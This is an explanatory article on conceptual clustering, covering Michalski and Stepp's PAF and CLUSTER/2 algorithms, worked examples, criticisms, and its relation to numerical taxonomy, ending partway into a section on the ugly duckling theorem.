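# Conceptual clustering: dividing data into groups that each carry a symbolic description

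## What conceptual clustering is

Conceptual clustering is a family of data analysis methods that divide a set of objects into groups and attach a description to each group. The description is a symbolic statement that a person can read and that any object either satisfies or fails. For example, a method might divide the animals in a zoo into groups and describe one group as "has feathers", provided that every animal in the group has feathers and no animal outside it does.

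The idea comes from Ryszard Michalski, a machine learning researcher. Michalski (1979), *Conceptual Clustering*, published in a French seminar series, offered a theory and a method for partitioning data into "conjunctive concepts", meaning descriptions that join several conditions with "and". Later authors usually cite a 1980 journal article on the same subject as the origin. Michalski continued the work with Robert Stepp, for example in Michalski and Stepp (1982), *Revealing Conceptual Structure in Data by Inductive Inference*.

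### What ordinary clustering returns

Clustering is the task of sorting objects into groups, or clusters, so that objects in the same group resemble each other more than they resemble objects in other groups. Unlike classification, it uses no labelled examples. Many clustering methods use a distance, a number that measures how different two objects are.

The best-known method is k-means. The user chooses K, the number of clusters. The algorithm picks K starting points, called centroids, and assigns every object to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the mean of its objects and repeats both steps until the centroids hardly move. According to *Clustering*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, the algorithm tries to minimise the sum of squared distances from each object to its nearest centroid, Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖², where xᵢ is an object and μⱼ a centroid.

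For example, the algorithm might divide six people aged 21, 23, 25, 60, 64 and 68 into two groups (K = 2), starting from poorly chosen centroids at 21 and 23. On the first pass, the 21-year-old is alone and the other five join the second group, whose centroid moves to their mean age, 48. The people aged 23 and 25 are now closer to 21 than to 48, so they switch groups. The centroids become 23 and 64, no further assignments change, and the algorithm stops. It always stops eventually, but an unlucky start can leave it with a worse division than the best one, so analysts often run it several times.

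Hierarchical clustering produces nested groups. In agglomerative, or bottom-up, clustering, each object starts as its own cluster and the algorithm repeatedly merges clusters. A linkage rule determines which clusters merge next. Under single linkage, the distance between two clusters is the distance between their two closest members. On the six ages, single linkage joins 21, 23 and 25 across gaps of two years, then 60, 64 and 68 across gaps of four, and finally the two groups across the 35 years between 25 and 60. A tree diagram called a dendrogram records the merges. Cutting the tree just below the last merge gives two clusters.

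The output in both cases is a membership list. The functions in scikit-learn return an array of integer labels, such as 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 for the six ages. K-means also gives the analyst the centroids, 23 and 64, which need not match any object in the data. It is easy to see that one group is young and the other old because there is only one attribute. With forty attributes, a centroid is a row of forty averages, and the analyst has to go back to the data to work out what the members have in common, if anything.

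The survey *Interpretable Clustering* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that groups applicants by age, gender, income and credit score. A conventional algorithm may separate the applicants well but leave it unclear which of those attributes made the difference. In conceptual clustering, forming a group includes finding a statement that distinguishes it from the others.

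### Items, transactions and covers

Conceptual clustering now mostly works on yes-or-no data and uses terms from market-basket analysis, the study of what shoppers buy together. *Mining Generalized Patterns from Large Databases using Ontologies* (2009) takes its examples from that setting, where a transaction is a customer's purchase and an item is a product. Researchers use the same terms for data unrelated to shopping.

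An item is an attribute that an object either has or lacks. In an example from Ben Hassine and Jabbour (2026), in *Enhancing Clustering*, the items for a flower might include petals, fragrance and radial symmetry. A transaction represents one object as the set of items it has. An attribute with several possible values becomes one item per value. Ouali, Loudni and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiently Finding Conceptual Clustering Models with Integer Linear Programming*, test their method on datasets including one of 958 tic-tac-toe boards. Each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, which makes 27 items, and every board has exactly nine of them. For a numeric attribute such as age, the analyst first chooses bands ("under 30", "30 to 59"), and each band becomes an item.

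An itemset, which many papers call a pattern, is any non-empty set of items, and it reads as "has all of these". The cover of an itemset is the set of transactions that contain every one of its items. Its support is the number of transactions in the cover, or sometimes their share of the data. For a dataset D and an itemset P,

cover(P) = {t ∈ D : P ⊆ t} and support(P) = |cover(P)|.

A longer itemset is a stricter demand, so adding an item either shrinks the cover or leaves it as it was.

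Ouali and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset small enough to check by eye, with eleven transactions and eight abstract items, A to H. The last three columns of the table show one way to divide the transactions into three groups, described as "has A", "has C" and "has B, E and G".

| Transaction | Items | Has A | Has C | Has B, E and G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A, B, D | yes | | |
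| t2 | A, E, F | yes | | |
| t3 | A, E, G | yes | | |
| t4 | A, E, G | yes | | |
| t5 | B, E, G | | | yes |
| t6 | B, E, G | | | yes |
| t7 | C, E, G | | yes | |
| t8 | C, E, G | | yes | |
| t9 | C, E, H | | yes | |
| t10 | C, E, H | | yes | |
| t11 | C, F, G, H | | yes | |

Each row has exactly one "yes". The supports are 4 for {A}, 5 for {C} and 2 for {B, E, G}, which add up to 11. Some transactions also meet part of the description {B, E, G}. Transaction t1 has B, and t3, t4, t7 and t8 have E and G, but none of these five has all three items, so they are not grouped with t5 and t6.

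If k-means had put t1 to t4 together, their centroid would be 1 for A, 0.75 for E, 0.5 for G, 0.25 for each of B, D and F, and 0 for C and H. The centroid contains more information than the description "has A", which doesn't show that three of the four transactions have E. But the centroid alone doesn't determine whether another transaction belongs to the cluster. To place t5, which also has E and G, one would have to compare its distances to all the centroids, whereas testing it against "has A" only requires checking whether it contains A.

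Only the eleven transactions in the table are guaranteed to fit exactly one description each. A twelfth with both A and C would fit two descriptions, and one with only D and H would fit none. In k-means, by contrast, an analyst can always assign a new transaction to its nearest centroid, however far away that is.

### The formal problem

Ben Hassine and Jabbour define the conceptual clustering problem by four conditions. Given a dataset D and a whole number K, the task is to find itemsets P₁, …, P_K such that:

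1. every Pᵢ is closed;
2. the covers are disjoint, so that cover(Pᵢ) ∩ cover(Pⱼ) = ∅ whenever i ≠ j;
3. the covers together make up the whole dataset, so that cover(P₁) ∪ … ∪ cover(P_K) = D;
4. there are exactly K clusters.

An itemset is closed if adding any other item would remove at least one transaction from its cover. The itemsets {B, E} and {B, E, G} both cover t5 and t6 only, so {B, E} is not closed, and the description of t5 and t6 is {B, E, G}.

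Conditions 2 and 3 together make the result a partition, a division in which every object falls into exactly one cluster. The itemsets {A}, {B} and {C} cover all eleven transactions, but they do not form a partition because t1 falls under both {A} and {B}. The covers of {A, E}, {B, E, G} and {C, F, G, H} do not overlap, but they leave out five transactions: t1, t7, t8, t9 and t10. Ouali and colleagues accept this second set under a looser version of the task, in which the analyst asks only for a minimum number of covered transactions (six, in their example).

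For K = 3, the strict version has three solutions on this dataset.

| Descriptions | Transactions in each cluster |
|---|---|
| {A}, {C}, {B, E, G} | 4, 5, 2 |
| {B}, {C}, {A, E} | 3, 5, 3 |
| {A, B, D}, {C, F, G, H}, {E} | 1, 1, 9 |

The division with {E} puts t1 and t11 into clusters of their own and everything else into one large cluster, whereas the division with {B} produces clusters of nearly equal size. All three divisions satisfy the four conditions, so an analyst needs another criterion to choose which one to report. Ouali and colleagues use a numerical score, and a different score can favour a different division.

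There may also be no solution, as with K = 2 in the small dataset. Only the closed itemsets {A}, {B} and {A, B, D} cover transaction t1, and whichever of them describes its cluster, no single itemset covers exactly the remaining transactions. The maximum is seven clusters, because the data contain four pairs of identical transactions and no description can separate identical objects. With seven clusters, every description is a whole transaction, and the analyst has gained little beyond the removal of duplicates.

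The same thing happens on larger data. Ouali and colleagues report that the tic-tac-toe boards have no conceptual clustering with K = 4. By contrast, k-means with K = 2 does produce two clusters from the eleven transactions. Getting no clustering is a practical inconvenience of the conceptual approach, but it is also informative, because it means that no set of K itemsets can divide the data without overlaps or omissions.

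### Two uses of "explainable clustering"

Some recent work calls conceptual clustering "explainable clustering". Ben Hassine and Jabbour use both terms for a partition into disjoint clusters, each with an explicit symbolic description, typically a closed itemset. They credit a 1986 work by Stepp and Michalski with introducing conceptual clustering, although Michalski's seminar paper came seven years earlier.

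Surveys use the term much more broadly. Hu and colleagues, who prefer "interpretable" and note that most researchers use the two words interchangeably, include any approach that makes the clustering process or its results easier to understand. Some of the methods in their survey select or extract features that people can understand before clustering begins. Others build the explanation into the clustering itself, or fit an explanation to the finished clusters of an opaque algorithm.

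The form of the explanation also varies. A decision tree assigns an object to a cluster through a sequence of questions about its attributes. Rules list the conditions for each cluster without putting them in sequence. A prototype is a representative example of a cluster, and a convex polyhedron is a region of the data space with flat boundaries. Hu and colleagues add short descriptions drawn from the meaning of the data, such as the attributes that characterise a community in a network. Conceptual clustering with itemsets is closest to the rule-based methods that build the explanation into the clustering, since an itemset is in effect a rule that joins its conditions with "and".

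The broad usage covers methods with quite different aims. Hu and colleagues compare a prototype to the centroid in k-means, so their family of methods can include output close to the kind that Ben Hassine and Jabbour contrast with conceptual clustering. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025), methods that explain a whole clustering typically build a decision tree, either directly while forming the clusters or indirectly by fitting it to labels from an algorithm such as k-means. The same paper introduces explanations for individual objects, which it also places under explainable clustering.

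The indirect route shows why the two senses should be kept separate. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) describes accuracy as a natural measure of how well a tree explains an existing clustering. Accuracy here is the extent to which the tree's assignments match the original ones, and each mistake makes the explanation worse. A tree can therefore be a good explanation and still put some objects in the wrong cluster. Under the four conditions above, a description cannot make such a mistake on the data it came from, because the cluster is defined as the cover of the itemset.

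## The original algorithm of Michalski and Stepp

In their 1982 paper, Michalski and Stepp presented PAF, an algorithm that searches for a clustering that meets the four conditions, and CLUSTER/paf, a program that runs it. Like k-means, PAF picks K starting points, builds a cluster around each, then picks new starting points and tries again. But its starting points are always objects from the data, and an object joins a cluster by satisfying the cluster's description, however far it is from the starting point.

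Their worked example divides ten strings of beads into two clusters (K = 2). Four variables describe each string, and each variable has three possible values.

### Selectors, complexes and sparseness

An event is a combination of values, one for each variable. The event space is the set of all possible events. Four variables with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible events, ten of which appear in the data.

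A selector is a condition on a single variable. It may allow one value, as in [x1 = 2], or several, as in [x1 = 1, 2], which means "x1 is 1 or 2". A complex joins selectors with "and", and any variable it leaves out may take any value. Complexes are slightly more flexible than the itemsets of the previous section. If each value of a variable is treated as an item, [x1 = 2] is an itemset with one item, but no such itemset can express [x1 = 1, 2], because an object must have every item in an itemset to match it.

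To count the events that a complex admits, multiply the number of values it allows for each variable. Sparseness is that count minus the number of objects in the data that the complex covers:

sparseness(α) = |R₁| × |R₂| × … × |Rₙ| − |cover(α)|,

where Rᵢ is the set of values that the complex α allows for variable xᵢ. For the bead strings, [x1 = 2] allows one value of x1 and all three values of the other variables, so it admits 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 events. Five of the ten strings have x1 = 2, so the sparseness is 27 − 5 = 22. In other words, the description also fits 22 strings that nobody observed.

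The total sparseness of a partition is the sum of the sparseness of its clusters. A low total means the descriptions fit the data closely. If the two descriptions cover all ten strings without overlapping, the total is the number of events they admit together, minus ten.

### Seeds and stars

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose K objects as seeds.
2. For each seed, build a star, which is the set of the most general complexes that cover that seed and none of the other seeds.
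3. Take one complex from each star, so that the chosen complexes are disjoint, cover all the objects and score as well as possible.
4. Compare the result with the best partition so far, choose a new seed from each cluster and return to step 2.

For the bead strings, total sparseness falls from 62 to 53 over the run, and two different partitions reach 53. The descriptions therefore cover 72 of the 81 possible strings at first and 63 at the end.

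Fisher and Langley (1985), in *Methods of conceptual clustering and their relation to numerical taxonomy*, reconstructed the closely related program CLUSTER/2 from published reports and worked through it by hand on five animals. The steps are easier to follow on this smaller dataset.

| Animal | Fertilisation | Body temperature | Heart chambers | Body covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal | internal | regulated | 4 | hair |
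| Bird | internal | regulated | 4 | feathers |
| Reptile | internal | unregulated | imperfect 4 | cornified skin |
| Amphibian 1 | internal | unregulated | 3 | moist skin |
| Amphibian 2 | external | unregulated | 3 | moist skin |

The variables have two, two, three and four possible values, so the event space contains 48 events. Suppose that K = 2 and the seeds are the mammal and the reptile. Each star then contains three complexes.

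| Star of the mammal | Star of the reptile |
|---|---|
| [covering = hair, feathers, moist skin] | [covering = cornified skin, feathers, moist skin] |
| [heart = 4, 3] | [heart = imperfect 4, 3] |
| [temperature = regulated] | [temperature = unregulated] |

Each complex rules out a single value, the one the other seed has. That is enough to exclude the other seed, and ruling out anything more would make the complex less general than it could be. Fertilisation doesn't appear because both seeds have the same value for it.

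With two seeds, a star has one complex for each variable on which the seeds differ. For the bead strings, each star has at most four complexes, each admitting 54 of the 81 events. Any two sets of 54 events must overlap, so the algorithm has to narrow the complexes to get a disjoint pair.

### Repairing overlaps

The two stars for the animals give 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of complexes. The temperature pair immediately separates the mammal and bird from the other three animals. The heart pair doesn't divide the animals into separate groups, because both amphibians have three heart chambers and so satisfy both descriptions.

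In a case like this, according to Fisher and Langley, the program moves the doubly covered objects to an exceptions list. It then replaces each general complex with the most specific one that still covers the cluster's remaining members. The description of the cluster containing the mammal and bird becomes [covering = hair, feathers] [heart = 4] [temperature = regulated] [fertilisation = internal]. The reptile, now alone, gets a description listing its own four values.

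The program then puts the exceptions back one at a time. It tries each exception in each of the K clusters, widening that cluster's description just enough to admit it, and keeps the best-scoring version. Amphibian 1 could go in either of two clusters, and the counts follow from the descriptions that Fisher and Langley give.

| | Amphibian 1 joins the mammal and bird | Amphibian 1 joins the reptile |
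|---|---|---|
| Events admitted by the two descriptions | 12 + 1 | 2 + 4 |
| Total sparseness | 9 | 2 |
| Conditions in the two descriptions | 7 | 8 |
| Variables with no shared value between the clusters | 2 | 3 |

The left-hand version has fewer conditions because its larger cluster includes both animals with regulated temperatures and animals with unregulated ones. The condition on temperature no longer excludes anything, so the program drops it. If the user cares most about simplicity, the program therefore groups the amphibian with the mammal and the bird. Fisher and Langley give priority to the difference between clusters, so they group it with the reptile. This grouping also scores better on sparseness.

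Amphibian 2 must also go in the reptile's cluster. If it joined the mammal and the bird, their description would have to allow moist skin, three heart chambers, unregulated temperature and external fertilisation. Amphibian 1 would then fit that description too, and the two clusters would overlap again. The final division puts the mammal and bird in one cluster and the reptile and both amphibians in the other. Fisher and Langley report that all nine pairs of complexes lead to this division.

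Sometimes an exception cannot be placed in any group without causing an overlap, so the program leaves it out of the partition as an "exceptional event". The covers then no longer make up the whole dataset, which violates the third of the four conditions, but the user learns which objects could not be placed.

The program also requires the complexes to be disjoint across the whole event space, including events that nobody has observed. This is stricter than the second condition, which only requires that no object in the data fall under two descriptions.

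### Keeping the search manageable

Nine pairs are easy to check, but the number of combinations grows quickly with K. A complex may need a separate condition to exclude each of the K − 1 other seeds, and each condition may use any of the variables. With four variables and five clusters, a star could contain up to 4⁴ = 256 complexes. Five stars of that size would give more than a trillion ways to choose one complex from each.

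PAF limits this in two ways. It bounds the stars, keeping only a set number of the most promising complexes in each. It also uses a best-first search, which builds a combination one star at a time and always extends the partial combination that looks best so far. Michalski and Stepp (1981), in *An Application of AI Techniques to Structuring Objects into an Optimal Conceptual Hierarchy*, describe this search as a version of A*, a standard algorithm that ranks partial solutions by their cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost.

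Both measures save time, but bounding the stars can also discard a complex that belongs to the best partition. Even with these shortcuts, Fisher and Langley estimated that the running time of CLUSTER/2 grows roughly as Mᴷ, where M rises in proportion to the number of variables and the average number of values they have. They thought the extensive search was worthwhile because it seemed to handle exceptional objects well and to find fairly good clusterings in poorly structured data. They compared CLUSTER/2 with RUMMAGE, a program that needs less computation. RUMMAGE divides objects by one variable at a time and generally misses clusters that only a combination of values can pick out.

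If the latest partition is better than the one before, the program refines it by choosing as each cluster's new seed a central object, one that is typical of the cluster's members. If there is no improvement, it chooses an extreme object, from the edge of the cluster, which gives different stars and may lead the search to a different division.

In Fisher and Langley's account, the search stops after a user-set number of iterations, and the program returns the best partition it has found. That partition may not be the best possible. If the search finds no partition with K clusters, one may still exist, whereas an exhaustive method can show that there is none, as with K = 4 on the tic-tac-toe boards.

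### Simplicity against fit

Sparseness is one of five criteria that Michalski and Stepp list for scoring a partition. The user ranks the criteria by importance. The program compares partitions on the first criterion and uses the later ones to break ties.

Fisher and Langley define three of the criteria used in CLUSTER/2. Fit is the number of objects in the data divided by the number of events that the descriptions admit, so high fit, like low sparseness, means that the descriptions are close to the data. Simplicity is greater when the descriptions contain fewer conditions in total. Inter-cluster difference is the number of variables for which two clusters' descriptions have no value in common, summed over every pair of clusters. The user can set a minimum for each criterion, which rules out partitions that do well on the first criterion and very badly on another.

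The order matters a great deal for the bead strings. The two-cluster answer that Michalski and Stepp published separates circles from non-circles. Its descriptions need only one variable, and each of the 81 possible strings satisfies exactly one of them. By the paper's formula, the total sparseness is therefore 81 − 10 = 71. That is well above the 53 the algorithm reached in the worked run, and is the highest total that two disjoint descriptions of these ten strings can have.

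This answer was probably chosen for its simplicity, since sparseness can't explain the choice. "Circles" and "non-circles" take one condition each, and any pair of disjoint descriptions needs at least two conditions in total. The partitions with a total of 53 need three. A complex over four three-valued variables can admit only certain numbers of events, and the only pairs of these numbers that add up to 63 are 27 with 36 and 9 with 54, both of which take three conditions.

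The other two clusterings each need one more condition than circles against non-circles, but they cover 18 fewer unobserved strings. A user who puts simplicity first will prefer circles against non-circles, and one who puts sparseness first will prefer either of the other two. The user could also set a minimum fit. The fit is 10/81, or about 12 per cent, for circles against non-circles and 10/63, or about 16 per cent, for the others, so a minimum of 15 per cent would exclude the simpler clustering.

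Total sparseness depends on the wording of the descriptions as well as on the grouping, so a total of 71 doesn't show that the circles form a bad cluster. For the five animals, "regulated temperature" and "unregulated temperature" together admit all 48 events, for a total sparseness of 43. The most specific descriptions of the same two clusters admit only ten events, which reduces the total to 5. The shorter descriptions are easier to remember, but the longer ones contain more information about the animals.

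The algorithm finds a structure that does well under the user's ranking of criteria, so it is hard to call the result *the* conceptual structure of a dataset. Letting the user choose the ranking is reasonable for exploring data, as long as anyone who reports a clustering also reports the ranking.

### Building a hierarchy

PAF produces a single division into K clusters. An outer loop builds a hierarchy by applying PAF to the whole dataset, then to each resulting cluster. The descriptions on the branches below each cluster are disjoint, and the program chooses them as a group.

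The user doesn't have to fix K for each division. In CLUSTER/2, as Fisher and Langley explain, the hierarchy-building part calls the partitioning part with several small values of K, such as 2, 3 and 4, and keeps the best result. This requires modified criteria, because partitions of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Sparseness tends to favour more clusters, and total sparseness is zero if every object is different and has its own cluster. The program adds one level at a time and stops when a new level doesn't improve on the last.

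Fisher and Langley worked out such a hierarchy by hand for nine animal phyla and eleven variables, with at most two branches at each point. The first division separates the two phyla with two cell layers, the sponges and the coelenterates (jellyfish and their relatives), from the seven with three. The next level separates the flatworms, nematodes and annelids, which have no respiratory system, from the molluscs, arthropods, echinoderms and chordates, which have one.

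The program builds one hierarchy from the top down and doesn't compare it with other complete hierarchies, so a poor division near the top affects everything below it. Michalski and Stepp nevertheless reported in 1981 that the hierarchies from their experiments had a simple conceptual interpretation and seemed to agree well with how people structure objects.

### Limits and successors

Michalski and Stepp acknowledged several limits, one of which is that the descriptions can only be conjunctions. A selector may list alternative values for one variable, but a complex can't list alternative combinations of values. Suppose a natural group consists of red blocks and blue spheres. The narrowest complex that covers both is [colour = red, blue] [shape = block, sphere], which also covers blue blocks and red spheres. If another cluster contains any of these, the program can't describe the group.

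The user also has to supply the variables. The algorithm can find that an existing variable separates the objects well, but it can't invent a new one. If the interesting difference between two groups of rectangles is the ratio of height to width, and the data include only height and width, no conjunction of selectors can express it directly. Under Michalski and Stepp's "conceptual cohesiveness", the similarity of objects depends on the concepts available to describe them, but the user has already settled many of those concepts by choosing the variables before the program starts.

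The algorithm also does not handle structured objects, which are made of parts whose relations to each other matter. A string of beads has an order, for example, but the program receives only four values for each string. A description can include the fact that a large bead comes before a small one only if one of the variables records it.

CLUSTER/2, the direct successor, kept the general method. Michalski and Stepp (1983), in *Automated Construction of Classifications*, tested it on data about microcomputers and plant diseases alongside 18 methods of numerical taxonomy, the older distance-based approach. The program accepts whole-number variables and variables whose values form a tree. For example, a shape variable might place squares and triangles under "polygon", so a description can use the broader term. Each object is still a flat list of values, even when the values themselves belong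 to a tree.

*How to Structure Structured Objects* (Stepp and Michalski, 1983) addressed the clustering of objects with parts, and the later program CLUSTER/S was designed for them. A description can then refer to an object's parts and the relations between them. This makes many more descriptions possible, so the search needs even more computation than it did with flat lists of values, where it already needed a lot.

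## Grouping by concept and grouping by distance

Michalski distinguished conceptual clustering from older methods by what the similarity of two objects depends on. Fisher and Langley follow this account and write it as three functions. In the simplest, f(A, B), the similarity of objects A and B depends only on their descriptions. Distance usually works this way. For example, two people aged 21 and 25 are four years apart, regardless of who else is in the data.

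In the second function, f(A, B, E), similarity also depends on E, the set of objects being clustered. Fisher and Langley's example is the numbers 1 and 9, which seem more alike among the numbers from 1 to 100 than among those from 1 to 10. One way to calculate this similarity is to divide the gap between the two numbers by the whole range and subtract the result from 1. The similarity of 1 and 9 is then 1 − 8/99, or about 0.92, in the wider range and 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11, in the narrower one.

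Conceptual cohesiveness is the third function, f(A, B, E, C), where C is the set of concepts available to describe the objects. Two objects are cohesive if some concept in C covers both and suits the data well. Whether two objects in a given dataset belong together can therefore depend on which concepts C contains.

### Two circles of points

Michalski and Stepp illustrated the idea with points that form two touching circles. Where the circles meet, point A on one circle is closer to point B on the other than to its neighbours on its own circle. A person would still see two circles and put A and B in different groups.

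Their illustrative formula for the cohesiveness of two points is

cohesiveness(A, B) = maxᵢ (nᵢ − 1) / areaᵢ,

where i runs over the geometrical figures in C that cover both A and B, nᵢ is the number of data points inside figure i, and areaᵢ is its area. Two points score highly if a single figure, densely filled with points, contains them both.

Suppose that each circle has 20 points, spaced one centimetre apart around the circumference, and that A and B are half a centimetre apart. Let C contain only circular bands the same size as the two circles and 0.2 centimetres wide. Each band has an area of 20 × 0.2 = 4 square centimetres. A band laid over A's circle covers all 20 of its points, so any two points on that circle score (20 − 1)/4 = 4.75. A band that covers both A and B crosses both circles and covers at most four points, so A and B score no more than (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75.

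Suppose instead that the only figure available for any two points is the straight strip, one centimetre wide, that joins them. The strip between A and B has an area of 0.5, so they score (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2 and are now the most cohesive pair on the page, while neighbours on the same circle score about 1. With only two points in each strip, the formula reduces to one divided by the distance, so ordinary closeness is a special case of conceptual cohesiveness with a very limited set of concepts.

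Only some distance-based methods fail on this example. Single linkage merges A and B first and can never separate them. K-means with K = 2 can find the two circles, because every point is nearer to the centre of its own circle than to the other centre. It would fail if the circles were concentric. Even when k-means succeeds, the analyst has to notice that the groups are circles.

### Groups that the language cannot express

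Fisher and Langley use a similar example, in which the available concepts are rings and narrow rings are considered good. They conclude that restricting the concepts a program can use also restricts the clusterings it can find. They add that no conceptual clustering program of the time could handle concepts as complex as a ring. Given the coordinates of the points, CLUSTER/2 could at best describe two circles side by side as "left" and "right", and it could not describe one circle inside another.

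The same limit applies to itemsets, even when distance clearly separates the groups. Suppose four patients each have three of the symptoms fever, cough, headache and fatigue, and each lacks a different one. Four other patients each have three of rash, itching, swelling and blisters, again each lacking a different one. Any two patients in the same group differ on two symptoms, and any two from different groups differ on six, so almost any distance-based method would find the two groups.

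However, no itemset describes either group, because no symptom is common to all four of its members. Each symptom occurs in three patients, so two itemsets can cover at most six of the eight, and no conceptual clustering with K = 2 exists. The smallest possible K is 4. One solution splits the first group into the three patients with fever and the one who has only the other three symptoms, and divides the second group in the same way.

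A doctor would easily understand a group defined by "at least three of these four symptoms". The method misses this group because its language can only describe groups whose members have all the listed symptoms, and a richer language would fix that. Fisher and Langley would ideally have a program search a large body of possible concepts, but the search already takes a lot of computation with simple ones.

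### When the description is made

Fisher and Langley divide conceptual clustering into two problems. Aggregation is deciding which objects go together, and characterisation is finding a concept that describes a given group. The natural approach would be to cluster the objects first, then pass each cluster to a program that learns descriptions from examples.

Most of the surveyed programs group the data and describe the groups together, choosing between possible clusterings by the quality of their descriptions, as CLUSTER/2 does. They can therefore choose a looser grouping that is easy to describe over a compact one that has no good description. If the analyst clusters first and describes afterwards, the descriptions cannot affect the grouping.

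Numerical taxonomy doesn't produce rules for group membership, which Fisher and Langley consider a major limitation for analysts who want to reason about new objects. A measure that takes the other objects into account, such as f(A, B, E), still has this limitation.

### The experiments of Michalski and Stepp

In numerical taxonomy, the analyst typically computes the similarity of every pair of objects and gives the resulting table to a clustering program. Rescaling the variables, using a different similarity measure or changing the rule for merging clusters may each lead to a different result.

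Michalski and Stepp ran 18 such variants on the ten strings of beads. The resulting groups had no simple conjunctive description and had to be described with disjunctions, statements of the form "either this combination or that one". The conceptual method produced groups like those people made when sorting the strings themselves.

The first of these findings is weaker evidence than the second. The conceptual program can only output groups with conjunctive descriptions, so it was certain to pass a test that penalises disjunctions. Agreement with people is a fairer test because neither method optimises for it, although ten strings is a very small sample.

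In 1983, Michalski and Stepp compared CLUSTER/2 with 18 numerical methods on two larger problems. One was classifying popular microcomputers, which had no correct answer, and the other was reconstructing a known classification of plant diseases. In both experiments, 14 of the 18 numerical methods gave results that Michalski and Stepp found hard to interpret and seemingly arbitrary. They reported that CLUSTER/2's results had a simple interpretation and corresponded well to the solutions people preferred.

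The disease data described 47 soybean plants, each with one of four diseases. CLUSTER/2 grouped the plants by disease without being told which plant had which. This is the strongest result, since plant pathologists had drawn up the categories for their own purposes. But the choice of variables probably helped. People who record plant symptoms tend to record the ones that distinguish diseases, and a method that looks for simple combinations of values will do well on such data.

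Four of the 18 numerical methods did better than the other 14, and an analyst who happened to pick one of those four would have had little reason to be dissatisfied with numerical taxonomy. But the analyst would have needed to know in advance which method to pick, or to run all 18 and choose the result that made sense, which amounts to judging clusterings by their descriptions.

### Dale's critique

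Two years later, Dale (1985) argued in *On the Comparison of Conceptual Clustering and Numerical Taxonomy* that these comparisons were too weak to support the conclusion. According to Dale, Michalski and Stepp had claimed that their results were so clearly superior that users should accept a program about ten times slower.

Dale's first objection concerns how the data went into the numerical methods. Coding, standardisation and the choice of similarity measure all affect the outcome, and Dale found considerable problems with each. For example, suppose one microcomputer has 16 kilobytes of memory and costs $500, a second has 64 kilobytes and costs $520, and a third has 16 kilobytes and costs $600. In kilobytes and dollars, the straight-line distance from the first computer to the second is 52 and to the third is 100, so the first belongs with the second. If the price is in hundreds of dollars,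 the distances become about 48 and 1, and the first computer belongs with the third.

A poor result from a numerical method may therefore reflect poor preparation of the data. CLUSTER/2 avoids this problem, since "has 16 kilobytes" is true or false whatever the currency. But it has a similar problem with numeric variables if the analyst has to divide them into bands. Setting the boundary between cheap and expensive at $510 will produce different descriptions from setting it at $550.

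Dale also objected that Michalski and Stepp used two different schemes to evaluate the results, so the comparison would be doubtful even if the clusters themselves were not in dispute.

Dale raised a more constructive objection, arguing that the ordinary agglomerative algorithm can be adapted to conceptual clustering without becoming enormously slower. Fisher and Langley also saw no reason why a conceptual method couldn't work from the bottom up, although their hierarchical examples all work from the top down.

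One simple adaptation is to merge the two clusters whose joint description has the lowest sparseness, instead of the two closest clusters. On the five animals from the previous section, this method first joins the mammal to the bird and one amphibian to the other, because the most specific description of each pair covers no unobserved animals. That leaves three clusters and three possible merges.

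| Next merge | Events admitted by the joint description | Animals covered | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile with the amphibians | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Reptile with the mammal and bird | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Mammal and bird with the amphibians | 24 | 4 | 20 |

The reptile joins the amphibians, which gives the same two clusters as the much longer search in CLUSTER/2. This shortcut never undoes a merge, and on other data the descriptions could overlap. Despite these weaknesses, it suggests that the early programs were slow because of how they searched, not because they judged clusters by their descriptions.

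Dale called the value of conceptual clustering "unproven", which seems right for the 1983 experiments. They show that the method can produce sensible, readable groups on two datasets, including one with a known answer, but they can't show that it is better than numerical taxonomy in general, because the numerical methods' results depend so much on how well the analyst prepares the data.

### Equal reach

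The dispute led Srivastava and Murty (1990) to prove, in *A comparison between conceptual clustering and conventional clustering*, that conceptual and conventional clustering can produce exactly the same classifications. Their proof starts from a set of axioms that they considered intuitively appealing.

Their explanation divides clustering into three phases: selecting the features, classifying the objects and generating descriptions. Conventional and conceptual clustering both need knowledge about the subject, but they use it at different points. In conventional clustering, most of it goes into selecting the features. Once an expert has chosen the right ones, a simple numerical measure of similarity is enough to classify the objects. In conceptual clustering, the knowledge takes the form of predefined concepts, which the program uses while classifying the objects.

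Conventional clustering can reproduce any conceptual clustering if we change the features. Starting from a finished conceptual clustering, we give every object one new feature per cluster, equal to 1 if the object satisfies that cluster's description and 0 if it doesn't. We then drop the old features or give the new ones far more weight. Objects in the same cluster are now almost no distance apart and objects in different clusters are far apart, so k-means or single linkage can reproduce the division.

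One can also go the other way by adding a concept. The eight patients had no conceptual clustering with K = 2 as long as the items were single symptoms. If the analyst adds the items "has at least three of fever, cough, headache and fatigue" and "has at least three of rash, itching, swelling and blisters", each group can be described by a single new item. The equivalence therefore depends on being free to change the features or the concepts. If the symptoms are fixed and only itemsets are allowed, a distance-based method can find a division that no conceptual clustering matches.

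The two approaches can reach the same groupings, but not always with equal ease. In the first construction, the analyst can compute the new features only after finding the descriptions, which was the hard part. Similarly, k-means could separate two concentric circles if each point's distance from the centre were its only feature, but someone would first have to suspect that the points formed circles. Where experts already know which features matter, conventional clustering probably takes less work.

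The two approaches also differ in their output. Even when they group the objects in the same way, only conceptual clustering states why the objects belong together. The conventional method generates descriptions in a separate final phase, which can go badly, as it did with the bead strings. The equivalence therefore undermines the claim that conceptual clustering finds better groups, but the method keeps its main practical advantage of describing the groups it finds.

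### The ugly duckling theorem

Both approaches depend on someone's choice of features or concepts. The physicist and philosopher Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem showing that counting every property the objects have does not avoid this choice. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's story of the ugly duckling, because it seems to imply that a swan and an ugly duckling are as similar as two swans.

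Suppose a nest contains two yellow ducklings and a grey cygnet. Duckling 1 hatched first. We can build other predicates from "is yellow" and "hatched first" using "and", "or" and "not". If predicates that are true of exactly the same birds count as one, there are eight in total.

| Predicate | Duckling 1 | Duckling 2 | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is yellow | yes | yes | |
| Is not yellow | | | yes |
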